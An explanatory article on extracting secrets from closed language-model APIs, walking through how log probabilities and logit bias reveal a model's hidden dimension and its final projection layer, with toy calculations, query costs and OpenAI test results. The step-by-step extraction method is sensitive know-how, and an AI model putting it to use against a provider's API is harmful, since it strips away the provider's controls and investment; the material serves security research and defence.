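# Security consequences of exposing embeddings and log probabilities from closed AI models

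## What a closed model keeps secret and what its API returns

A large language model is a file of weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Many developers keep that file on their own servers and let customers use the model only through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The customer sends text and gets text back. This is called closed deployment, and it is how most people use models such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

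Some APIs return or accept more than text. A customer may be able to see how probable the model rated each word, make chosen words more or less likely, or buy an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a document. Developers use these features for ordinary engineering, but the outputs also carry information about the model that computed them. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the complete last layer of two OpenAI models using these features, for under $20 in queries. Other researchers have tried to recover hidden prompts and the private text behind stored embeddings. How much these attacks weaken the security of closed deployment depends on what the outputs contain.

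### One query, step by step

Suppose a customer sends the words "The cat sat on the". The service splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its ID number in a fixed vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and GPT-4 has about 100,000. The model looks up each ID in a table that holds one vector (a list of numbers) per token, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as adding something to the vector at each position. Attention blocks bring in information from earlier positions, and feed-forward blocks then process the result. The vector that leaves the last layer at the last position is the hidden state, h, and the model predicts the next token from h alone.

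The hidden state is short compared with the vocabulary. Its length, the hidden dimension, runs from 4,096 to 8,192 in the LLaMA models. To get from there to 32,000 scores, the model multiplies h by a matrix W that has one row for each token. W is the projection layer, and the scores it produces are the logits. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities, so the whole final stage fits on one line:

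p = softmax(W·h), where softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to 1. Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, h = (1, 0.5). If the rows of W are (1, 2) for "mat", (0, 2) for "sofa" and (−1, 2) for "moon", the dot products of these rows with h give logits of 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Log probability |
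|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | −0.408 |
| sofa | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | −1.408 |
| moon | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | −2.408 |

The service then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, so it picks "mat" about two times in three. It adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next position. A customer with text-only access sees the chosen word but none of the numbers.

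The last column holds the natural logarithm of each probability. It is never above zero, and a value near zero means the model was nearly certain. Log probabilities differ by the same amounts as the logits, so "mat" leads "sofa" by exactly 1 in both columns. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) explains that sets of logits that differ only by a constant produce the same distribution, so logits of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same probabilities. A full list of log probabilities therefore gives every logit minus the same unknown number.

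### Log probabilities and logit bias

Customers do not normally get the full list, and Carlini and colleagues knew of no production service that returned every logit. Some services offer top-K access, which returns log probabilities for only the K most likely tokens at each position. With K = 2, the toy model's API would return −0.408 for "mat" and −1.408 for "sofa", and leave out "moon". OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main APIs, lists a maximum K of 20, though support varies by model. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that providers truncate the list mainly because full outputs are large and expensive to send, and perhaps also to prevent abuse.

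Developers want these numbers because an answer alone includes no measure of confidence. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a Google tutorial, has Gemini label the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral. In the example output, "Neutral" has a log probability of −0.0214, "Positive" −4.8219 and "Negative" −5.6293, which convert to about 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%. A program can accept any label above, say, 90% and pass the rest to a person. The same numbers can also be used for autocomplete, or as a rough check on whether retrieved documents support a system's answer.

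A high probability does not mean that the model's answer is correct, though. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) includes a test in which a model reads an article about the mathematician Ada Lovelace and judges whether it contains enough information to answer a question. For two questions that the article only partly covers, the model answered "False" to one with 99.14% probability and "True" to the other with 99.59%.

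Logit bias lets the user change the logits before the softmax. The user chooses tokens and a number for each, and the service adds each number to that token's logit. OpenAI accepts values from −100, which effectively bans a token, to 100, which effectively forces it. In the toy model, a bias of +2 on "moon" raises its logit to match that of "mat", and the probabilities become 42% for "mat", 16% for "sofa" and 42% for "moon". The logits of "mat" and "sofa" still differ by 1.

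Developers usually want logit bias so they can constrain a model's output. In *We need a logit_bias parameter*, a developer posting as O_P asked Google for the setting because their company was moving products over from OpenAI, and many of those products used it to ban words or to force a choice from a short list such as yes or no. OpenAI warns on its help page that a ban on "time" can fail because the model may still write "Time" or spell the word out from smaller tokens.

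### Three meanings of "embedding"

The word "embedding" causes a good deal of confusion in this literature, since writers use it for three different objects.

The input embedding table holds one vector per token ID. The entry for "bank" is the same whether the sentence is about rivers or money. Some models use a single matrix for both this table and the projection layer, which is called weight tying. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Qwen3 family ties the two in models of up to 4 billion parameters and separates them from 8 billion upwards, and that most models with many billions of parameters now keep them separate. The paper also compares tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, an open model. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the tied model's shared matrix had an average similarity of 0.719 to the untied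 model's output matrix and 0.525 to its input table. Weight tying helps explain why Carlini and colleagues call W the "embedding projection layer". It also means that anyone who recovers a tied model's projection layer has recovered its input table to the same degree.

Some papers also call the hidden state h an embedding. Finlayson and colleagues call it a "contextualized embedding" and use "embedding size" to mean the hidden dimension. Unlike a row of the input table, h depends on all the preceding text. Log probabilities are computed from h, so they can reveal information about it, but the vector itself stays on the server.

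Embedding services sell another output, the text embedding. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* describes it as a vector, or list of numbers, whose distance from another measures how related the two texts are. Customers use embeddings for search, clustering, recommendations and classification. They come from models built for the purpose. For *Gemini Embedding 2*, Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026) started from the weights of Google's Gemini and trained further so that matching queries and passages end up close together. Their model computes one vector per token, averages them, and multiplies the average by a matrix to get a vector of the chosen length, 3,072 numbers.

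That last step makes the returned embedding different from the model's hidden state. The length of a Gemini text embedding is a design decision, and customers can also use shorter versions of 1,536 or 768 numbers, so the length does not reveal the width of the model behind it. For text embeddings, the more pressing worry is what someone could learn about the input text from the vector.

### What closed deployment protects

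Secrecy most obviously protects the investment in the model. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) cites a hardware cost of $61,000 for one training run of a model with 340 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. It adds that the design work and the search for good settings often cost more than the final run. Collecting the data also costs money. A rival who can rebuild the model from its answers avoids most of these costs. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) points out that a provider that plans to recover its training costs through fees on future queries loses out as soon as copying the model is cheaper than continuing to pay for it.

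Keeping the weights on its own servers also lets a provider refuse requests, close accounts and retire a model. OpenAI's reference page describes some of these controls: an identifier that helps the company detect users who break its policies, a moderation setting that can block an input or an output, and announced shutdown dates for dozens of models, including 11 December 2026 for GPT-5. The provider can't apply any of these controls to a copy running on somebody else's machine.

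Providers also want to keep their models' design and training data secret. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, hardware, training method and data, citing "the competitive landscape" and the "safety implications of large-scale models". Google likewise withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2. Carlini and colleagues interpret the safety argument as a claim that a model is easier to attack when more is known about it. Training data raises a privacy concern, because extracting a model can expose the data it was trained on. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this with kernel logistic regression, a type of classifier that stores some of its training examples inside the model. When they extracted one that recognized handwritten digits, they also recovered recognizable images of the training digits.

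An attack can harm one of these interests without harming another. A competitor who learns a model's hidden dimension knows something about its design but still has no model to run. Someone who trains a good imitation has a usable product, free of the provider's controls, and may know nothing about the original's architecture. Finlayson and colleagues think API-only access "may foster a false sense of security", but whether they are right could well depend on the interest.

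### Accuracy and fidelity

Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters or behaviour from its answers to queries. Jagielski and colleagues divide it by aim. In accuracy extraction, the attacker wants a copy that gives correct answers. In fidelity extraction, the attacker wants a copy that gives the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones. For example, if a spam filter lets one particular scam through, a copy that catches the scam is more accurate but less faithful. An attacker who wants to test messages on the copy before sending them needs it to miss the same scam.

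The strictest form of fidelity is functional equivalence, where the copy O′ satisfies O′(x) = O(x) for every possible input x. Even a functionally equivalent copy can have different weights from the original. In many networks, the outputs stay the same if one doubles the weights going into a neuron and halves those coming out, or reorders the neurons within a layer, so queries can at best identify a model up to such symmetries.

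Matching a model's accuracy is much easier than matching its individual answers, which is called fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier for photographs of house numbers using 4,000 queries and the original's training images without their labels. The copy was 97.07% accurate, compared with 97.36% for the original. In a test of fidelity on small pictures of clothing, they trained the copy with the original's training data and the same random seeds, but the two models still agreed on at most 93.7% of test images. On random inputs, they agreed 65.7% of the time. Tiny variations in how graphics processors carry out arithmetic were enough to make training runs diverge. Training on a model's answers can produce a copy with similar accuracy, but an exact match requires solving for the weights directly.

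### Extraction before language models

The direct approach began with much simpler models. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues attacked the prediction services of Amazon and BigML, where customers could upload data, train a model and query it. They trained the target models in their own accounts. Both services returned a confidence value with each prediction, which the attacks used to recover the model. In logistic regression the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−(w·x + β))), where x is the input and w and β are the secret parameters. Inverting the outer function gives a linear equation in w and β, so d + 1 queries are enough to solve for all the parameters of a model with d input features. Two such models on Amazon took 650 and 1,485 queries. Two decision trees on BigML took 1,150 and 4,013, with the confidence value used to identify the branch that an input had followed. All four copies matched their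 targets on every input tested. Without confidence values, attacks that used only the predicted labels still matched their targets on more than 99% of possible inputs, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

In 2019, Milli and colleagues showed that an attacker who could obtain gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, could copy a two-layer neural network almost perfectly. Jagielski and colleagues then did so with ordinary queries, provided the service returned its outputs at very high precision. Others extended the method to deeper networks. Most of these attacks relied on a component called ReLU, which makes the network's output a surface of flat pieces. Two pieces meet where a neuron switches on or off, and the change in slope there reveals that neuron's weights.

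Language models could not be attacked in the same way. Carlini and colleagues list the obstacles: the inputs are tokens, which an attacker cannot change by tiny amounts; the networks use attention and activations other than the ReLU; they are orders of magnitude larger than any model extracted before; and their outputs have limited precision. Carlini and colleagues started from the final layer, W, whereas earlier attacks had worked upwards from the input layer.

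## How output scores reveal a model's hidden dimension

For every prompt, the model computes its output scores by multiplying a short hidden state by the same matrix, the projection layer W. Someone who collects enough sets of scores can therefore work out the length of the hidden state, called the hidden dimension, d.

### The rank argument

Suppose a toy model has four tokens in its vocabulary and a hidden state of two numbers. The rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). If a prompt produces the hidden state (1, 2), its dot products with the four rows give the scores (1, 2, 3, 0). A second prompt produces the hidden state (3, 1), which gives the scores (3, 1, 4, 5), and a third produces (2, 3), which gives (2, 3, 5, 1).

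The last set of scores adds nothing new, because it equals 1.4 times the first set plus 0.2 times the second. For the third token, for example, 1.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 5. The same weights relate the hidden states, since 1.4 × (1, 2) + 0.2 × (3, 1) = (2, 3), and multiplying by W preserves weighted sums. Any hidden state in this model is a weighted sum of (1, 2) and (3, 1), so every later set of scores will be a weighted sum of the first two.

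Mathematicians call vectors linearly independent if none of them is a mixture of the others. The rank of a collection is the largest number of independent vectors in it. Carlini and colleagues state the argument as a short lemma. Put the scores from n prompts into a matrix Q, one column per prompt, and put the matching hidden states into a matrix H in the same way. Then Q = W·H. H has only d rows, so its rank is at most d, and multiplying by W cannot raise it:

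rank(Q) ≤ d

The two sides are equal if W and H both have rank d. Carlini and colleagues argue that a lower rank for either matrix is very unlikely, because all the hidden states, or all the rows of W, would have to lie in a space of fewer than d dimensions.

An outsider sees Q but never W or H. Each added prompt raises the rank of Q by one until the rank reaches d, where it stays. To see it level off, the outsider needs scores from more than d prompts and for more than d tokens, though those tokens can be a small part of the vocabulary.

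Researchers knew about this limit for years before anyone used it to study closed models. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) treats it as a limit on what a language model can express, since a model with a short hidden state cannot produce every pattern of probabilities that real text might require. In a blog post, Carlini and colleagues say they discovered the attack in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realized it would work on the APIs of production models. Finlayson and colleagues found the same weakness independently, and both groups published in March 2024.

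### From log probabilities back to scores

Log probabilities differ from logits by a constant that changes from prompt to prompt, which distorts the count. The table shows the toy model's three prompts.

| Hidden state | Logits | Log probabilities | Centred values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 | −2.44, −1.44, −0.44, −3.44 | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, −1.5 |
| (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 | −2.42, −4.42, −1.42, −0.42 | −0.25, −2.25, 0.75, 1.75 |
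| (2, 3) | 2, 3, 5, 1 | −3.19, −2.19, −0.19, −4.19 | −0.75, 0.25, 2.25, −1.75 |

The coefficients 1.4 and 0.2 don't work for the log probabilities. They give −3.90 for the first token, but the true value is −3.19. The changing constants add a direction in which all the tokens' values rise or fall together, so the three lists have rank 3, one more than the hidden dimension.

Centring fixes this by subtracting the average of each prompt's list from every entry in that list. Adding a constant to the whole list raises the average by the same amount, so the constant cancels, and log probabilities give the same centred values as logits. The recipe works again in the last column: 1.4 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × (−0.25) = −0.75. Centring would lose a real dimension only if some hidden state could raise every token's score equally, which no hidden state in the toy model can do.

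The constant stays unknown, at least in exact arithmetic, but it isn't needed to find the hidden dimension. Chen and Gong (2026) showed in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that rounding errors can leak the constant when a service adds a logit bias.

### Singular values and rounding

Real models also round their numbers, sometimes to 16 or even 8 bits. After rounding, no list of scores is an exact weighted sum of the others, so a strict count of independent lists would keep rising with every prompt. Both groups therefore used singular values, which measure how much each direction contributes to the scores.

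Each list of scores can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per token. The first singular value measures how far the points spread from the origin along the direction where they spread most. Each later value measures the spread along the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. The toy model's three lists of logits have singular values of 9.48, 3.77 and 0. The third is 0 because the three points lie on a plane through the origin. If a rounding error turned the 5 in the last list into 5.1, the values would be 9.52, 3.79 and 0.03, and the third would still be more than a hundred times smaller than the second.

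In a real model, the singular values also fall sharply after the last true direction, because the remaining values come only from rounding errors. Carlini and colleagues find the largest ratio between one value and the next and take its position as the hidden dimension. They tested this method on six open models whose hidden dimensions are public.

| Model | True width | Width found |
|---|---|---|
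| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 |

According to the blog post, Pythia 1.4B's missing dimension comes from normalization, a step that rescales the hidden state just before the projection layer. Pythia's version, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the hidden state's entries, which removes one dimension. This may not be the whole explanation, because LayerNorm usually adds a fixed vector afterwards, which restores the lost dimension, according to an appendix to the paper. The larger Pythia model also showed all 4,096 dimensions.

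The same quirk shows whether a model uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm, a common alternative that skips LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean. If one subtracts the average response from all the responses, the fixed vector cancels and the count drops by one for a model with LayerNorm. The count does not drop for a model with RMSNorm. Carlini and colleagues saw the drop in two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, but not in Gopher-7B, a DeepMind model that uses RMSNorm.

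The estimate for GPT-2 Small was further off, at 757 instead of 768. To find out why, Carlini and colleagues examined the model's hidden states for 10,000 queries and found that they varied in only 757 directions. When they ran the model at higher precision, all 768 dimensions appeared, but the last dozen or so were much weaker than the rest. The method had correctly measured the model's effective dimension, the number of directions it uses in practice. With clean data, then, the result is a lower bound on the model's designed width, and usually a very close one.

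### The model image and gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and colleagues use the term "image" for the space that contains all of a model's outputs. In the toy model, the third score always equals the sum of the first two, and the fourth equals twice the first minus the second. No prompt can produce the scores (1, 2, 4, 0), because they break the first rule. The image is the set of all scores that obey both rules, and it has two dimensions.

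Someone who knows a model's image can calculate a full set of scores from only some of them. Any two scores are enough to work out all four in the toy model, and d scores are enough to work out those for the whole vocabulary in a real one. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this makes a full set of scores from gpt-3.5-turbo, which then powered much of ChatGPT, about 25 times cheaper to obtain. Images also differ between models, so they can help identify which model produced an output. However, many matrices share the same image, so recovering W itself takes further work.

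Finding the image requires enough full sets of scores, but OpenAI's API returned only the top few log probabilities. Both groups used logit bias to raise other tokens into the top few. Finlayson and colleagues first tested their method on open Pythia models with widths from 512 to 1,024, and each time the singular values dropped at exactly the model's width. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo. They estimated the cost of learning the model's width this way at under $1,000.

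The singular values fell sharply between positions 4,600 and 4,650, but Finlayson and colleagues think the true width is most likely 4,096. Designers usually choose a power of two, or a sum of powers of two, and errors in the data can only push the estimate up. Errors were a concern because OpenAI's API sometimes returned different results for the same query. Each corrupted output can add a direction, so 504 of them could make a width of 4,096 look like 4,600.

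A dimension of 4,096 would mean that more than 8% of the outputs were corrupted. The other candidate, 4,608 (4,096 + 512), falls inside the measured range and so requires hardly any errors. A forum post, *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, adds a hardware argument for 4,608. Nvidia's A100 chip splits matrix multiplication across 108 processing units, and both 108 and 4,608 are divisible by 9, which makes it easier to divide the work evenly. The post gives 4,608 about even odds. The published data seem to fit 4,608 at least as well as 4,096, so "about 4,096" is best read as an informed guess.

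Carlini and colleagues measured the width of two other versions of the model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, and OpenAI confirmed that the results were exactly right. At OpenAI's request, they did not publish the numbers and deleted the data. The confirmation shows that the method works on large production models, but outsiders have no figure to compare with Finlayson and colleagues' estimate for version 0125.

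Providers have since made this kind of measurement much harder. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial APIs no longer offer logit bias and return a log probability only for the token the model chose, although OpenAI's reference page still lists up to 20. The paper shows that the chosen tokens' log probabilities are still enough for a rough estimate of the model's width. Across 32 open models, the estimates were off by 23% on average. Four were exactly right and 12 were within 10%, while the worst were off by about half or more.

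This method used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the method of Carlini and colleagues. A typical target took about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at, say, $1 per million. Few attackers would pay that much for a rough estimate, so the restrictions have probably protected the exact width quite well.

### Guessing a model's size from its width

People care about width mainly because it hints at the total number of parameters. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a standard approximation for a model with L layers:

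N ≈ 12 · L · d²

Each layer of a standard transformer with hidden dimension d has about 4d² parameters in its attention block and 8d² in its feed-forward block. A model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 and 32 layers therefore has about 6.4 billion parameters, excluding the embedding table, which is a small share of a large model.

The width does not reveal L, so an outsider has to assume that the designers followed the usual practice, as many do. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), lists models with widths of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 that have 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, respectively. Other developers' models follow much the same pattern. A table in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) gives about 6 billion parameters for GPT-J and 6.7 billion for one of Meta's OPT models, both with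 a width of 4,096. Assuming this pattern, Finlayson and colleagues suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo had around 7 billion parameters.

Estimating parameter count from width, based on how the two are usually paired, seems to have worked well for ada and babbage. Carlini and colleagues found widths of 1,024 and 2,048, which in the GPT-3 family correspond to 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI had already guessed the same sizes by comparing the models' benchmark scores with those in the GPT-3 paper. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, ada scored 43.4% and the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 scored 43.6%. Babbage scored 54.5%, against 54.7% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

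Designers can break with custom, though. Finlayson and colleagues defend their guess by saying that any other parameter count would make the network unusually narrow or wide for its number of layers, and that such networks are not known to perform well. Experiments by Kaplan and colleagues weaken this argument, because a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss (a measure of prediction error) of a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. The wide model has only about 1.3 billion parameters by their formula, while custom would suggest 7 billion or more.

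The guess fails more badly for mixture-of-experts models. These replace the feed-forward block in each layer with several parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) distinguishes a model's total parameters from its active parameters, the ones it uses for each token. Adding experts raises the total without changing the width. Finlayson and colleagues call this design an important exception to their rule.

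Models of the same width can have very different numbers of parameters. Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, has the same width and number of layers as the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, but *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) puts its total at 46.7 billion parameters. It has eight experts per layer and uses two at a time. OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models are an even clearer case. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), both have a width of 2,880, but one has 128 experts per layer and the other has 32. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, gives their totals as 116.8 billion and 20.9 billion parameters.

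| Model | Width | Layers | 12 · L · d² | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 6.7B | 4,096 | 32 | 6.4 billion | 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion |
| Mixtral | 4,096 | 32 | 6.4 billion | 12.9 billion | 46.7 billion |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 24 | 2.4 billion | 3.6 billion | 20.9 billion |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2,880 | 36 | 3.6 billion | 5.1 billion | 116.8 billion |

For gpt-oss-120b, the formula that estimates size from width and number of layers gives less than a thirtieth of the total parameters, even with the correct number of layers. The formula comes closer to the number of active parameters, but for Mixtral it still gives only half the true figure. If gpt-3.5-turbo was a mixture-of-experts model, its width is a poor guide to its total size. The forum post includes a guess that the total could be three or four times 7 billion.

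Outsiders can also estimate a model's size without knowing its width. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses 1,400 questions about obscure facts, on the theory that a model has to memorize such facts and that a larger model can store more of them. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) sets a lower bound on size from how accurately a model continues passages of well-known books and documents. Both methods need only a model's text output, so outsiders can roughly estimate its size even if the provider hides every log probability.

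## Extracting the projection layer of production models

In early 2024 OpenAI's API returned only the top five log probabilities, but a customer could combine them with logit bias to work out the score of every token. Carlini and colleagues used these scores to recover the projection layer W, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

### How logit bias exposed hidden scores

In the first toy model, an API that returned the top two log probabilities left out "moon", whose logit of 0 was 2 below that of "mat". (With only three tokens, the customer could find "moon" by subtraction, because the probabilities sum to 1. In a real vocabulary, tens of thousands of tokens share the remainder.)

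Suppose the customer adds a bias of 5 to "moon". Its logit rises from 0 to 5, which puts it in first place, and the API now returns log probabilities of −0.066 for "moon" and −3.066 for "mat". With the bias, "moon" is 3 above "mat", so the customer can subtract 5 to find that its true logit is 2 below that of "mat".

The same calculation works for any hidden token i, given a reference token R that stays visible:

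zᵢ − z_R = (yᵢ − y_R) − B

Here z is a token's original logit, y is the log probability that the API returns after the bias, and B is the size of the bias. Biasing "moon" also lowered the log probability of "mat" from −0.408 to −3.066, because "moon" took most of the probability. But this effect lowers every token's log probability by the same amount, so it cancels when the customer subtracts one log probability from another.

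When each response includes five log probabilities, one is used for the reference token and the other four can give new scores. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that getting the scores for a full vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 25,000 calls. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the recovered scores matched the true ones to 23 bits, or about seven decimal digits.

A second method drops the reference token and uses all five values to reveal new scores. In theory it needs fewer queries, but in practice it needed more than twice as many and gave half as many correct digits. A large bias gives the five promoted tokens almost all the probability, and the method depends on the tiny remainder, which rounding errors can easily obscure.

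Limiting the size of the bias would not have been enough to hide the scores. Carlini and colleagues considered a hypothetical API that returns only the top token's log probability and allows no bias except −1. This bias cannot move a hidden token to the top, but it lowers that token's probability and slightly raises the probabilities of the others. In the toy model, a bias of −1 on "moon" raises the log probability of "mat" from −0.408 to −0.349, from which an attacker can calculate that "moon" had a probability of 9%. The method gave only about six correct bits per score because the changes it measures are small.

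### A matrix in unknown coordinates

Recovering W takes little further work once someone has enough complete lists of scores. The second toy model, with four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, produced the scores (1, 2, 3, 0) for its first prompt and (3, 1, 4, 5) for its second. Writing these two lists side by side as columns gives a matrix with one row per token, like W.

| Token | True row of W | Recovered row |
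|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (1, 3) |
| Second | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Third | (1, 1) | (3, 4) |
| Fourth | (2, −1) | (0, 5) |

The recovered matrix contains different numbers from the true one but can produce exactly the same outputs. For the third prompt, the true matrix turned the hidden state (2, 3) into the scores (2, 3, 5, 1), and the recovered matrix gives the same scores from the vector (1.4, 0.2). In general, the recovered matrix equals W·G, where G is a square matrix that converts between the two sets of coordinates. In this example, the columns of G are the first two hidden states, which the attacker never sees. For real models, Carlini and colleagues build the recovered matrix's columns from a singular value decomposition of all the lists of scores, which reduces rounding errors, but G is still unknown.

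Some facts about the model stay the same after the change of coordinates. In both columns of the table, the first row is exactly halfway between the second and the fourth, so the first token's score is always the average of two other scores and can never be the highest on its own. Finlayson and colleagues note that real models can also have tokens that never have the highest score, and that the model image is enough to find them.

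The recovered matrix doesn't preserve the lengths of the rows or the angles between them. The true rows for the first two tokens have the same length and are at right angles, while the recovered rows have different lengths and are 45 degrees apart. Someone who has only the recovered matrix can't tell from the angles which tokens the model treats as similar, or what any single entry of the hidden state represents.

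The attack recovers the "complete" last layer in the sense that the recovered matrix has a row for every token, but it determines W only up to an unknown invertible matrix G. Since W·G has the same image as W for every such G, this is equivalent to knowing the image of W. Finlayson and colleagues also describe the two groups' results as corresponding in this way.

Carlini and colleagues proved that no set of queries can determine the projection layer exactly. A second model could keep all its internal vectors in rotated coordinates, with each layer's weights undoing the rotation on the way in and restoring it on the way out. This model would have a different projection layer but give the same scores for every prompt, so an attacker couldn't tell from the scores which of the two models is behind the API.

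An attacker could still narrow the possibilities to rotations and reflections. The normalization step before the projection layer in effect places all the hidden states on a sphere. W stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid, and the scores lie on its surface. By fitting the ellipsoid, the attacker could learn how W stretches space but not the rotation. For a model as wide as ada, this would cut the unknowns in G from about 1,050,000 to about 524,000. The attacker would also recover the lengths of the rows and the angles between them, apart from the normalization layer's own scaling.

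Carlini and colleagues showed that this works on Pythia-14M, a very small open model, but judged that it would take too much computation for large production models. The computation can grow with the sixth power of the model's width, so doubling the width could multiply it by 64.

*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains the same procedure geometrically and tests it on an artificial model with a hidden dimension of 64. The recovered matrix matched the true one, up to a rotation, to within machine precision. When Khilar added random noise to the scores, the estimated hidden dimension stayed correct at every noise level tested, but the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise. The matrix therefore seems much easier to protect than the hidden dimension.

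In principle, the rounding of stored weights could reveal the rotation. Providers often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, so it can take only certain values. Probably only one of the candidate matrices W·G has entries that all fit those values. Carlini and colleagues note that no efficient general method is known for the class of problems that includes finding this matrix, although particular cases may be easier.

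### When the hidden states are public

The ambiguity disappears if the attacker can compute the hidden states. In *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) studied text classifiers built from a public encoder, a network that turns text into a vector, and a private final layer. Anyone can run the encoder on a sentence and query the API for the classifier's log probabilities on the same sentence. This gives the attacker the final layer's inputs and outputs, which are enough to solve for its weights with linear equations. One constant per input dimension stays unknown, but the copy still behaves identically because softmax cancels the constant's effect.

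They tested the attack on classifiers built on BERT, a public encoder from Google. One task was to label a sentence as positive or negative, and the other was to choose among three possible relations between two sentences. In some classifiers the encoder was frozen, so training changed only the final layer. In others, training also changed the encoder. The table gives the results for BERT-base, the larger of the two versions tested.

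| Task | Encoder | Accuracy of the original | Agreement of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Frozen | 75% | 100% |
| Sentiment | Retrained | 91% | 83% |
| Sentence pairs | Frozen | 43% | 100% |
| Sentence pairs | Retrained | 83% | 44% |

The perfect copy of the frozen sentiment classifier took only 769 queries, one more than the encoder's width. But the frozen classifiers were much less accurate than those whose encoders had been trained, so they were less useful to copy. Once training had changed the encoder, the attacker's vectors no longer matched the real ones. On sentence pairs, the copy then agreed with the original only 44% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing among three answers.

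Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues partly made up for this by training their own copy of the encoder on the target's outputs, then solving for the final layer. With enough queries, this raised accuracy by up to 3 percentage points over training alone. They could also use ordinary sentences from the task as queries, which makes the attack hard to distinguish from normal use.

Carlini and colleagues call their method quite similar. The main difference is that they had to recover the final layer from the scores alone, because nobody outside OpenAI could compute the hidden states of its models.

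### The test on OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, the only production models for which they had advance permission. OpenAI confirmed that the researchers had found the exact hidden dimension of all five.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the dimension | Cost of the full layer | Error in the full layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
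| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | Not run |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | Not run |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | Not run |

Extracting the full layer costs more than finding the width because W has a row for every token, while an attacker can find the width from the scores of slightly more than d tokens. The full attack on ada used up to 20 million queries, but it cost little because ada was a small, cheap model and each query was very short.

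To calculate these errors, Carlini and colleagues found the matrix G that best aligned their result with OpenAI's real weights, then measured the typical difference between entries. On the open models they had tested earlier, a randomly initialized matrix had an error of about 0.02. The error for babbage was 0.0007, almost 30 times smaller, though that baseline may not be a fair comparison for babbage. The low errors show that the recovered matrix was accurate apart from G. An attacker could not calculate G this way because the alignment requires the real weights, and for ada G contains more than a million unknown numbers.

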